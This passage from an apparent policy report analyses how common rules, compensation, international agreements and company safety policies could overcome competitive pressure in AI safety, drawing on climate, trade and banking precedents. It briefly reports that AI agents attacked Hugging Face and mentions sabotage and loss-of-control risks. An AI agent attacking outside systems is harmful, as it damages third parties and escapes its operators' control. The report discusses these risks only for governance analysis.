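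The EU's two numbers are close to a direct test of the whole argument, because the EU was ready to do nearly twice as much in a joint effort as it would do alone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a party risks little by making an offer that depends on everyone else if the others are likely to refuse.

### The matching game and its tests

In *Global Carbon Pricing*, Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2015) illustrate the idea with a game. Ten players have $10 each and choose how much to pledge to a common pot. A referee enforces the pledges. The money in the pot is doubled and shared equally, so each dollar returns 20 cents to the player who put it in. A selfish player therefore pledges nothing, and if all ten are selfish, each ends up with $10.

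Now the referee changes one rule and collects only the lowest pledge from each player. If the player with the lowest pledge raises it by a dollar, the ten players together put in $10 more, which doubles to $20 and returns $2 to each of them. Nobody can lose by pledging the full $10, because nobody pays more than the lowest pledge. All ten therefore pledge $10 and leave with $20 each, though they are as selfish as before.

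The referee enforces pledges in both versions, so enforcement alone does not explain the difference. Cramton and colleagues compare the situation to speed limits. If drivers chose their own limits, policing them would be useless because everyone would already be driving as fast as they wanted. Drivers will accept a common limit lower than almost any of them would choose for themselves, because it slows the others too.

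Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the idea in a Munich laboratory with 500 participants. In groups of four, people could invest in a project that paid off for the group but lost money for the investor. In the main treatments the four differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. They first chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals. Each group used one of three designs:

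- **Own amount:** each member committed only itself, as countries do under the 2015 Paris climate agreement.
- **Separate amounts:** members negotiated a list with an amount for each of them, as countries tried to do at Kyoto, and it took effect only if every negotiator agreed to it.
- **Common minimum:** each member proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined.

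The table gives average investment as a share of the level that was best for the group.

| | Own amount | Separate amounts | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Agreements not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical members, agreements enforced | 41% | 58% | 57% |

Negotiations over separate amounts failed mainly because people could not agree on a list of amounts. Only 43% ended in a deal, though those deals were ambitious, at 87% of the best level. The common minimum did little to discourage people from joining, since 82% joined, compared with 83% and 88% under the other designs. Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the common minimum and by no more than 14 under the others, which fits the comparison with speed limits.

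When the members were identical, a common minimum did no better than separate amounts for each member, because equal contributions were the obvious deal. A uniform rule therefore seems to help most when the parties differ. A more detailed bargain might work between two evenly matched AI powers but probably not among twenty unequal ones.

Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that their result may not carry over to real negotiations. Governments face a much harder task than four people at computers, and a design that adopts the lowest proposal lets the least willing participant decide the outcome. They note that this could prevent any real cooperation among 192 countries.

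A more realistic test gave similar results. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt organised one-day climate conferences for students at six universities in Germany and Switzerland (*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, 2022). At each university, one committee of ten "countries" negotiated individual emission targets, while another negotiated a uniform carbon price. The price committees agreed on substantially larger cuts for 2050 and, to the researchers' surprise, more of their countries signed.

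Part of the reason was that the delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia feared that high carbon prices abroad would reduce demand for their fuel, so they offered to join in exchange for a lower price. A reluctant country may thus sign a common rule in order to weaken it. The price committees also had an extra incentive, because the organisers told them that a border tax would accompany the carbon price. That tax may explain some of the additional signatures.

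Compulsory membership makes the least willing party more of a problem. Hofmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which everyone had to take part and the lowest proposal applied to all. About 60% of the groups raised their minimum close to the best level by the end, but the other 40% kept theirs low throughout.

### A government that profits from being lax

Some governments have good reason to refuse any common rule. Suppose one of the four has a b of only 0.5, perhaps because it expects little harm from AI, while the other three are as before and choose 1. Acting alone, the lax government chooses 0, because a first unit of stringency would gain it 0.5 in safety and lose it 1 in position. It gets 1.5 from the others' rules and 1 from being laxer than they are, so the status quo is worth 2.5 to it.

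The government's favourite common rule is nb/c = 2, which would bring it 4 in safety and a burden of 2, for a net value of 2. That is less than the 2.5 it gets with no common rule, because being the laxest country attracts business worth 1. Without that business, the status quo would be worth only 1.5, and the government would sign. A country that hopes to become a haven for AI developers is in this position, and appeals to the common interest will not change its payoffs.

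The other three governments could pay the lax one to join. A common rule of 8 would raise each one's payoff from about 5.2 to 32, a total gain of roughly 80, while the lax government's payoff would fall from 2.5 to −16. The three could compensate it for this loss of 18.5 and keep most of their gain. They would do better still with a rule of 6.5, which would require only about 10.6 in compensation. Each of the three would then keep 27.3 after paying its share, compared with 25.8 under a rule of 8. Having to compensate a reluctant government leads the others to seek a less strict rule, and 6.5 is also the common rule with the highest total payoff for the four.

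Payments between countries bring back some of the complexity that a single number was supposed to remove. In the same symposium, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole point out that one carbon price and n national transfers make n + 1 numbers to negotiate, as many as one world cap and n quotas. Weitzman replies that much less money is at stake with a price. At $40 a ton, permits for the world's 2015 emissions would have been worth $1.4 trillion, and countries would fight over who received them. Under a uniform price, each country keeps its own revenue, so transfers only have to address the smaller cost of cutting emissions. Cramton and colleagues would simplify the transfers with a formula that makes payments to poor countries proportional to the agreed price, which would give those countries a reason to vote for a high one.

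Compensating countries for accepting a rule also gives them a reason to hold back. Gollier and Tirole observe that countries do less now partly because they hope for compensation in later negotiations. This incentive would be strong with AI because nobody can observe how much a government fears an accident, so a government with a b of 2 could pretend that its b was 0.5.

It can still be worth paying a single holdout a lot to cooperate. Cramton and colleagues give the example of ten equal countries, one of which refuses to cooperate whatever the others do. Of the remaining nine, one will tolerate no defectors, another will tolerate one, and so on up to a country that will tolerate eight. The refusal drives out the least tolerant country, its departure drives out the next, and eventually nobody cooperates. A common commitment alone would not prevent this, but adding a payment to the holdout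 might.

### Consent to the rule

Weitzman's assembly can set a price only after enough countries have agreed to accept its votes, which he admits is "truly a heroic assumption at the present time". States are free to refuse, and even a government that likes the rule may be tempted to. If the other three in the AI model bound themselves to 8 whatever happened, the fourth would do best to stay at 1 and get 56.5 instead of 32. If the rule came into force only when all four accepted it, the fourth would get 32 by accepting and 7.5 by refusing. This condition works only if the other three really would abandon the rule after one refusal.

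*Negotiating a uniform emissions tax in international environmental agreements* (McEvoy and McGinty, 2018) models Weitzman's tax when countries can choose whether to join. When the countries are identical, the tax attracts no more members than emission caps do and cuts emissions no further. The countervailing force leads members to favor a strict rule, but it doesn't lead countries to join.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of AI developers in which voluntary consent has advantages of its own. It builds on Han's earlier race model, in which the dilemma occurs when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

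In the 2021 version, two developers can agree to be safe before they compete, and the pact holds only if both sign. A developer that signs and then breaks the pact is slowed down, either by its partner, which also harms itself by punishing, or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without being punished. The pact would mean little if breaking it went unpunished, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to be safe can't credibly promise to stay safe unless something external enforces the promise.

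Han and colleagues compare the pact with sanctions on everyone who takes risks. If punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, these sanctions suppress risk-taking even across much of the range below 33%, where developers would be better off taking the risk. If punishment takes as much from the punisher as from the offender, much unsafe behaviour persists between 33% and 78%, where developers would be better off without it. The pact improves on both results. At low risk, most developers openly decline to sign. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy is to sign, keep the promise and punish those who break it, but to drop all precautions against a rival that refuses to sign.

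The pact works because of that response to refusal. A developer that stays out never meets a careful rival it can overtake, so refusing is advantageous only if two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. The threshold for that is 33%, not 78%. As with a common rule, each developer has to compare everyone being safe with everyone being unsafe.

This is a worrying way to get cooperation on AI safety, because developers drop their precautions whenever a rival refuses to sign. Like the earlier version, the model leaves out bystanders, which makes an honest refusal look harmless and sanctions on everyone look worse than they would if bystanders were counted. Some developers also sign the pact to exploit those who keep it when punishment is burdensome.

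Human players also seem to respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people from an online panel played companies in a two-player race with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models, people's behaviour did not differ clearly between the 60% and 90% treatments, but unsafe choices were associated with the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice. These associations are only suggestive because they come from exploratory analysis. If they hold, a rule that makes the rival behave safely may reduce unsafe choices more than a warning about a company's own risk.

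### Whether AI safety has anything like a carbon price

Carbon suits Weitzman's scheme unusually well because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and a country's average carbon price is its carbon revenue divided by its emissions. AI safety has no comparable unit. The four-government model uses abstract units of stringency, which real negotiators would have to replace with something they could count.

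A uniform price on emissions also has an advantage that a uniform safety rule lacks. Countries that can cut emissions cheaply respond to the price by cutting more, so the world reduces emissions at the lowest cost. A rule that requires the same tests of everyone is more like an equal quota. In the model, a government for which regulation is twice as burdensome (c = 2) should ideally adopt rules of 4 while the others adopt 8, but a common rule sets the same level for all of them.

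The pace of progress may be the closest thing to a single dimension. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in these terms, using one variable for how far the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. In the arrangement it analyses, a firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

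Such a maximum distance between capability and safety could serve as a common rule. If a government asked for a tighter limit, it would bind every other country too, so the countervailing force would apply. However, the model assumes that capability and safety can be measured on the same scale, and negotiators have no agreed way to compare the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions with an AI system's abilities. The limit would also stop the leader first, and the leader might see it as a quota aimed at itself.

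Another approach is to charge AI labs for the risk. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, and would charge them a fee. A Pigouvian fee matches the harm an activity does to others, so the fees together would cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that cooperation allows. Labs would join out of self-interest, because the benefit of sharing is supposed to exceed the fee.

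A fee on catastrophe risk would require negotiators to measure that risk, but two governments could disagree about its size by a factor of a thousand. Economists also disagree about the harm from carbon, but Weitzman's scheme can work despite this because each country votes according to its own estimate and all of them can still count the tons.

Crude numerical standards are easier to find than full measures of safety. Governments could agree on a minimum number of months of outside testing before a release, or on a minimum share of computing power that developers must devote to safety research. Such a minimum applies to everyone in the same way, so it counters the competitive pressure to loosen rules. But it captures only part of what makes a system safe, and a developer could meet the testing requirement with months of poor tests.

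The countervailing force does not strictly need a price or even a natural unit. Weitzman accepts that countries could first agree on a formula for dividing up world emissions and then vote on the total, so that a lower total would lower every country's quota. He rejects the idea for climate because he thinks they would never agree on the formula. China and India would refuse equal percentage cuts, and the United States and Japan would refuse equal quotas per person.

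AI negotiators might find the equivalent step easier. Experts could write a safety standard with several increasingly strict grades, and governments could negotiate only which grade applies to all of them. A government that pushed for a higher grade would be accepting stricter requirements in return for the same from everyone else. Bargaining over the standard clause by clause would undo this exchange, because each government would defend exemptions for its own industry. The talks would then resemble the Munich negotiations over separate amounts, more than half of which ended without a deal.

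## How an international rule binds a government against later pressure at home

A government that agrees to a strict standard must keep to it for years as its own companies ask for exceptions and new ministers take office. So far, this report has used "commitment" to mean a promise to other governments. A government can also commit by binding its own future decisions, and it can have a reason to do so even without foreign rivals.

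### Plans that a government will later want to drop

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when a government adopts it, but abandoning it later would serve the same goals better. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the protection. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

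Patents are a second example. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but inventors would invent less if they expected this. Governments therefore promise a patent term in advance.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if officials make the best choice in each period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later officials will choose in the same way. Such a policy can produce worse results than a fixed rule. This can happen even when officials are far-sighted and well informed, because nothing makes later officials consider how people's earlier decisions depended on what they expected those officials to do.

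An AI law could fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that from 2030 every frontier model must undergo six months of outside testing. Developers can either prepare for the tests or build their businesses around rapid releases. If most choose rapid releases, enforcing the law in 2030 would interrupt services that hospitals and banks depend on, and granting an exemption would do less harm. Developers who foresee the exemption have little reason to prepare.

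A boom without accidents adds to the pressure. After several quiet years, companies can argue that the tests waste time, and officials who never saw the original danger may agree. But the lack of accidents is weak evidence against the tests, because the tests may have prevented them.

In the four-government model, a boom can make a government better off leaving the common rule, even if the rule then collapses. Under the best common rule, 8, each government gets 32. Suppose lobbying during the boom then doubles one government's political cost of regulating, so that its c rises from 1 to 2. Its burden rises from 32 to 64, which equals its safety benefit, so it gets 0. If it left and the rule collapsed, it would choose 0.5, the others would return to 1, and it would get 7.25.

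Before the boom, fear of a collapse was enough to keep this government in, because it valued the rule at 32 and a collapse at 7.5. Now it prefers the collapse, and it will stay only if leaving carries a penalty of more than 7.25. Officials who foresaw the lobbying would have accepted such a penalty at signing, since they valued the rule at 24.5 more than having none. They could also have chosen a milder rule. The government would keep a rule of up to about 6.9 through the boom without a penalty, as long as the others would abandon the rule if it left.

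### Trade agreements as protection against lobbies

Officials who foresee the lobbying may also benefit from it, for example through campaign contributions, so it is less obvious why they would give up the power to grant favours. *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1996; journal version 1998) offers an answer from trade policy, using a model with three steps.

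1. The government decides whether to commit itself to free trade.
2. Investors decide which industries to put their capital in.
3. If the government has made no commitment, an industry lobby offers it contributions in return for a tariff. By then the capital cannot move.

In the third step, the lobby must at least compensate the government for the harm the tariff does from then on. But investors saw the tariff coming in the second step and put too much capital into the protected industry. The harm from this overinvestment is already done when the bargaining starts, so the lobby pays nothing for it.

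Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tariff is worth 16 to the lobby, does 10 of harm once capital is in place, and has already caused 5 of harm by attracting too much investment. Suppose also that the government values a unit of contributions as much as a unit of public welfare. If the two sides split the gain from their bargain evenly, the lobby pays 13. The government gains 3 from the bargain, but the earlier harm of 5 leaves it 2 worse off overall, so it would rather have signed the agreement.

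A government that bargains well enough to collect the full 16 ends up 1 ahead and does not sign. A government whose investors cannot move their capital does not sign either, because there is no excess investment to prevent. The agreement therefore appeals to a government that likes contributions but gets too little for its favours.

In *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements*, Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (2005) extend the model to two large countries whose tariffs also harm each other. When governments want strongly enough to escape lobbies, those that care more about contributions agree to deeper tariff cuts, because they would otherwise have granted more protection. As an example, they cite the view of Fernando Salas and Jaime Zabludovsky that the main benefit of the North American Free Trade Agreement for Mexico was a firmer commitment to open trade and investment.

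The second model also explains why lobbies allow such agreements. Owners who can move their capital out of an industry before its protection ends lose little, so they fight the agreement less. If capital moves slowly, the lobbies pay to keep some protection in the near term but not in the distant future, and tariffs fall gradually. Companies might likewise resist an AI rule less if it took effect two or three years after signature, because they could plan their next products around it.

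Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare find that governments prefer a maximum tariff to an exact one. Under a maximum, a lobby has to keep paying to stop the government from setting the tariff below it, which makes investment in the protected industry less attractive. The AI equivalent is a minimum standard that any country may exceed.

The argument is probably weaker for AI than for trade. A factory that survives only behind a tariff loses its value when the tariff is removed, whereas a data centre is useful under strict or lax rules. The excess investment would go mainly into products designed for quick release and systems that outsiders cannot easily inspect. If developers can adapt these cheaply, a government loses little by keeping its freedom to bargain.

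### Weak at home, strong abroad

Pressure at home also affects the negotiation itself. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam describes international bargaining as a game on two levels. Negotiators try to reach a deal with one another, and each also needs approval at home from a legislature, a ministry or an important interest group. Putnam calls the deals that would win that approval a negotiator's "win-set", and an agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

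Putnam, following Schelling, argues that a small win-set can be an advantage. Suppose negotiators in the four-government model are discussing a common rule of 8, and one can show that her legislature will reject anything above 4. The others would get 24 from a rule of 4 and only 7.5 without a deal, so they have good reason to give way. But if another legislature insists on at least 6, the talks fail, even though all four governments would gain from any rule between 4 and 6. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate how difficult their legislatures are.

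Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. He argues that in each country a faction within the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not have won without that pressure. An AI agreement could help a safety agency that is losing to the trade ministry, but it could do little in a country where nobody in government wants the rule.

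### The Basel accord of 1988

Banking is a well-documented case of regulators seeking an international solution to a domestic problem. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists the regulation of banks' soundness among the fields where time inconsistency matters. A government may say it will let reckless banks fail, but once a large bank is failing, a rescue often does less damage than letting it fail. One remedy is to make banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive for banks, so a country that requires more of it than other countries do puts its own banks at a disadvantage.

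In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other countries followed. The nine largest American banks had lent developing countries nearly three times their own capital. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, many legislators saw this as a rescue of the banks and wanted something in return. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 required regulators to set minimum capital levels. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which operated with less capital. The act also required regulators to seek similar standards abroad.

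The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading industrial countries, was the natural forum, but it made slow progress. American regulators and the Bank of England negotiated with each other instead and announced a common capital standard in January 1987. They supervised New York and London, the two main centres of international banking, and indicated that they could apply the standard to foreign banks there. Japan had been reluctant, but its banks needed access to both cities, and it joined the talks that year. The Basel Committee published the final accord in July 1988.

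The accord required internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Ordinary company loans counted in full, home mortgages at half their value, and the bonds of rich countries' governments not at all. A bank with $100 million of each had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

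Scholars disagree about what the American regulators wanted. In *Capital Rules* (2004), David Andrew Singer describes them as caught between voters and banks. If banks fail, an angry legislature intervenes, but if the rules are too strict, the banks lose business and complain to the same legislature. When a financial shock or stronger foreign competition leaves no domestic rule that satisfies both, regulators look for an international one. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), start from the same conflict but consider the accord a transfer of wealth, in which American politicians gave voters stricter rules and made foreign banks, above all Japanese ones, bear much of the burden.

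The threat to Japanese banks fits Oatley and Nabors's account better than a story in which every country wanted sounder banks. Britain's role fits Singer's account, since the Bank of England had been embarrassed by its rescue of Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984. If the accord was meant to take business from Japan, it apparently failed. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) studied share prices in seven countries around 19 events leading up to the accord and found that only shareholders of Japanese banks gained significantly, by about 32%.

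The Basel accord's 8% minimum for bank capital worked well as a restraint on later governments. Critics blamed the new rules for a shortage of credit in the American recession of 1990–91, but regulators kept both the minimum and the deadline for meeting it. No later version of the accord has lowered the minimum.

The way banks and governments calculated the 8% was much easier to change. In 1998 Japan let its struggling banks count gains on revalued land as capital. Basel II, a 2004 revision, let large banks estimate risks with their own models. When American regulators tested the method, required capital fell by about 15% overall and by about a quarter at the median bank. They added limits before adopting it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Basel III required more and better capital.

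Rivalry between countries returned over the last part of Basel III. In 2023, American regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital by about 16%. After banks campaigned intensely against this, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced in 2024 that he would seek about 9% instead. In January 2025, the Bank of England postponed its own version by a year, citing uncertainty about American plans. The accord had no legal force of its own, so each country had to write its own rules and could wait for the others. Governments could similarly weaken an AI agreement's requirement for "six months of testing" without changing the text, by relaxing what counts as a test.

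### How hard each legal form is to leave

The Basel accords are not legally binding, so they don't show how much a binding agreement would add. For an American president, that depends more on what Congress has done than on whether the agreement is called a treaty.

| Form | How the United States joins | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president gives notice, unless Congress has forbidden it |
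| Agreement approved by Congress | The president, with a majority in both houses | The president may give notice, but the law that carries it out stays until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | The president alone, after any notice period |
| Statute with a reciprocity clause | Congress passes a law that applies while other countries keep similar ones | Congress repeals it, or the other countries drop theirs |
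| Political declaration | The president or other officials | No legal step |

Treaties are much harder to join than to leave. *Treaties Don't Exist*, a forum post on the American procedure, notes that 94% of US international agreements completed between 1946 and 1999 took forms other than treaties, and that a tax treaty signed with Chile in 2010 was not ratified until 2023. By contrast, President George W. Bush ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 with six months' notice and no vote.

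Executive agreements can change with every election. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, but the agreement's notice period delayed each departure.

In the United States, a domestic statute is the stronger restraint. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it could attach a similar condition to an AI treaty. A reciprocity clause directly addresses the competitive disadvantage and can encourage other countries to act. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protected foreign chip designs if their home countries protected American ones, and Japan passed its own law the following year. But a foreign law can look equivalent and go unenforced, which would give domestic companies grounds to demand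 release from the rule at home.

Political declarations mostly state shared intentions. By 2024, Britain, Japan, Australia and others had joined the American declaration on military AI, which CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes as a blueprint for consensus and not a binding treaty. A domestic executive order is about as easy to undo. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, Trump's order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. A later president could revoke it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

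### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI treaty already has legal force on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) explains that a framework convention is a treaty that sets up regulation in two steps. Usually the parties agree on general principles first and add detailed obligations later, often in separate protocols.

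The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify it, including at least three members.

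The convention exempts much of what an agreement on frontier AI would need to control. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, which would include a frontier model that a company trains and tests internally. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that the convention does not specifically address the danger of human extinction, and that its drafters deliberately kept the principles general.

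Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, which it had already passed, so ratifying added little to its obligations. Within three months of ratifying, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The convention was not yet in force, but its general wording would probably have permitted the delay even if it had been. A party can leave with only about three months' notice.

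The convention might still become the first step toward a stricter system if its parties add protocols with measurable duties. Technology leaders' warnings have increased the demand for firmer rules. In September 2026, Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that those warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) is more doubtful and asks whether international law should govern the technology at all.

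### Binding the next government

The democratic objection to binding governments this way is that voters expect a new government to be able to change the rules. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years. The objection is stronger for AI, because officials who write a rule today know little about the systems it will cover in ten years. The rule may also be bad from the start. In Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's 2005 model, lobbies influence the agreement as well as later policy, so a binding agreement can keep voters from undoing the lobbies' terms.

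Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that international commitments can strengthen domestic democracy by limiting the power of special interests. A few companies with much to gain from an exemption will organise to get it, while the millions of people who would each bear a small extra risk usually won't organise to oppose it. A legislature that has made an international commitment to refuse such exemptions may therefore serve the majority better than one that remains free to bargain over them.

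The reply works only if the public's goals have stayed the same. Time inconsistency, as Kydland and Prescott define it, arises even when everyone agrees on a fixed objective. If voters learn that a rule is useless, or decide that they care more about faster medical research than about a small risk, the theory gives no reason to hold them to the old plan. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a government has changed its mind or given in to a lobby.

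Agreements can make exit possible but slow. Trade law's escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend a commitment when imports seriously injure a domestic industry. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) analyses such clauses for governments that cannot know, when they negotiate, how strong later pressure at home will be. An AI agreement could allow a similar temporary suspension and require two years' notice for full withdrawal. In the United States, the notice period would include at least one congressional election before a decision to leave took effect.

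## Why AI companies ask to be regulated together

Companies offer a more direct test of the argument than governments do, because several AI developers have published both what they will do alone and what they think the whole industry should do. If competition holds them back, they should promise less alone than they would accept as a rule for everyone. In the four-government model, each government chooses a stringency of 1 when acting alone but wants a common rule of 8. Four companies with the same payoffs would each write a modest safety policy and lobby for a strict law.

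### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests its models for severe risks and which safeguards it requires before a release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) quoted critics of the update, including Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In May 2026 OpenAI confirmed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, that it would keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework.

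The last condition requires OpenAI to stay stricter than a careless rival but sets no minimum gap. If OpenAI's stringency were 8 and the rival's 1, OpenAI could drop to just over 1, provided it judged the added risk to be small.

Whether that judgement is reasonable depends on the danger. Criminals who want help with a weapon will use the least guarded model, so a careful company's safeguards prevent less harm once a capable model is available without them. Loss of control is different, because each company's system is a separate danger. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of losing control of a system. The total risk is 9.6%, and it would still be 7.8% if one company eliminated its share. All five can carry on because each can truthfully say its own contribution is small.

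In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. The company added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it might relax its safeguards. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to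 regulate.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the condition central. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that some of the measures Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry were previously unilateral commitments. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet. It changed its policy because of a penalty it expects, and in the four-government model an expected penalty has the same effect as a real one.

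The policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and another for what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| When AI systems can | Anthropic alone | Every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present protections | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
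| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Carry out serious sabotage in settings that rely on them | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that they will not |
| Automate research, above all on AI itself | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and get outside review | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

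Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard in the first and third rows. It does not say the same of the second and fourth rows, where the standard would probably require security that can withstand hackers working for capable states. The two columns therefore differ most where safety is likely to be most expensive, as one would expect from the argument.

A common rule could also lower the cost of protecting AI models, the expensive part of compliance. Anthropic notes that developers and states bound by a credible safety regime would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their models. The four-government model leaves out this saving because its burden factor c is the same with or without an agreement.

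An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
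- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match for similar effort, it will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means able to replace Anthropic's own researchers or to speed up AI progress dramatically. The promises don't require Anthropic to delay in a close race against one careless competitor, the case it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. It says it would still strongly consider pausing. If it goes ahead mainly because others would create the risk anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision, and it must publish what it did to encourage regulation.

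The promise to match careful competitors is the hardest to keep. As with a common rule in the four-government model, a company gains by breaking the promise unless the others would drop their precautions in response. The promise also applies only when all competitors are careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it.

### From Amodei's essay to the White House accord

By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for federal rules. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Later that month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies to publish their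 safety practices were no longer enough.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he thinks the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

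Amodei divides the work according to who can do it. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress require cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination needs government help to be legal. Agreement with authoritarian states requires governments. This division closely matches how much ground a company would lose to rivals by acting alone, which is little if it admits evaluators but could be a great deal if it slows down. With coordination, he writes, developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

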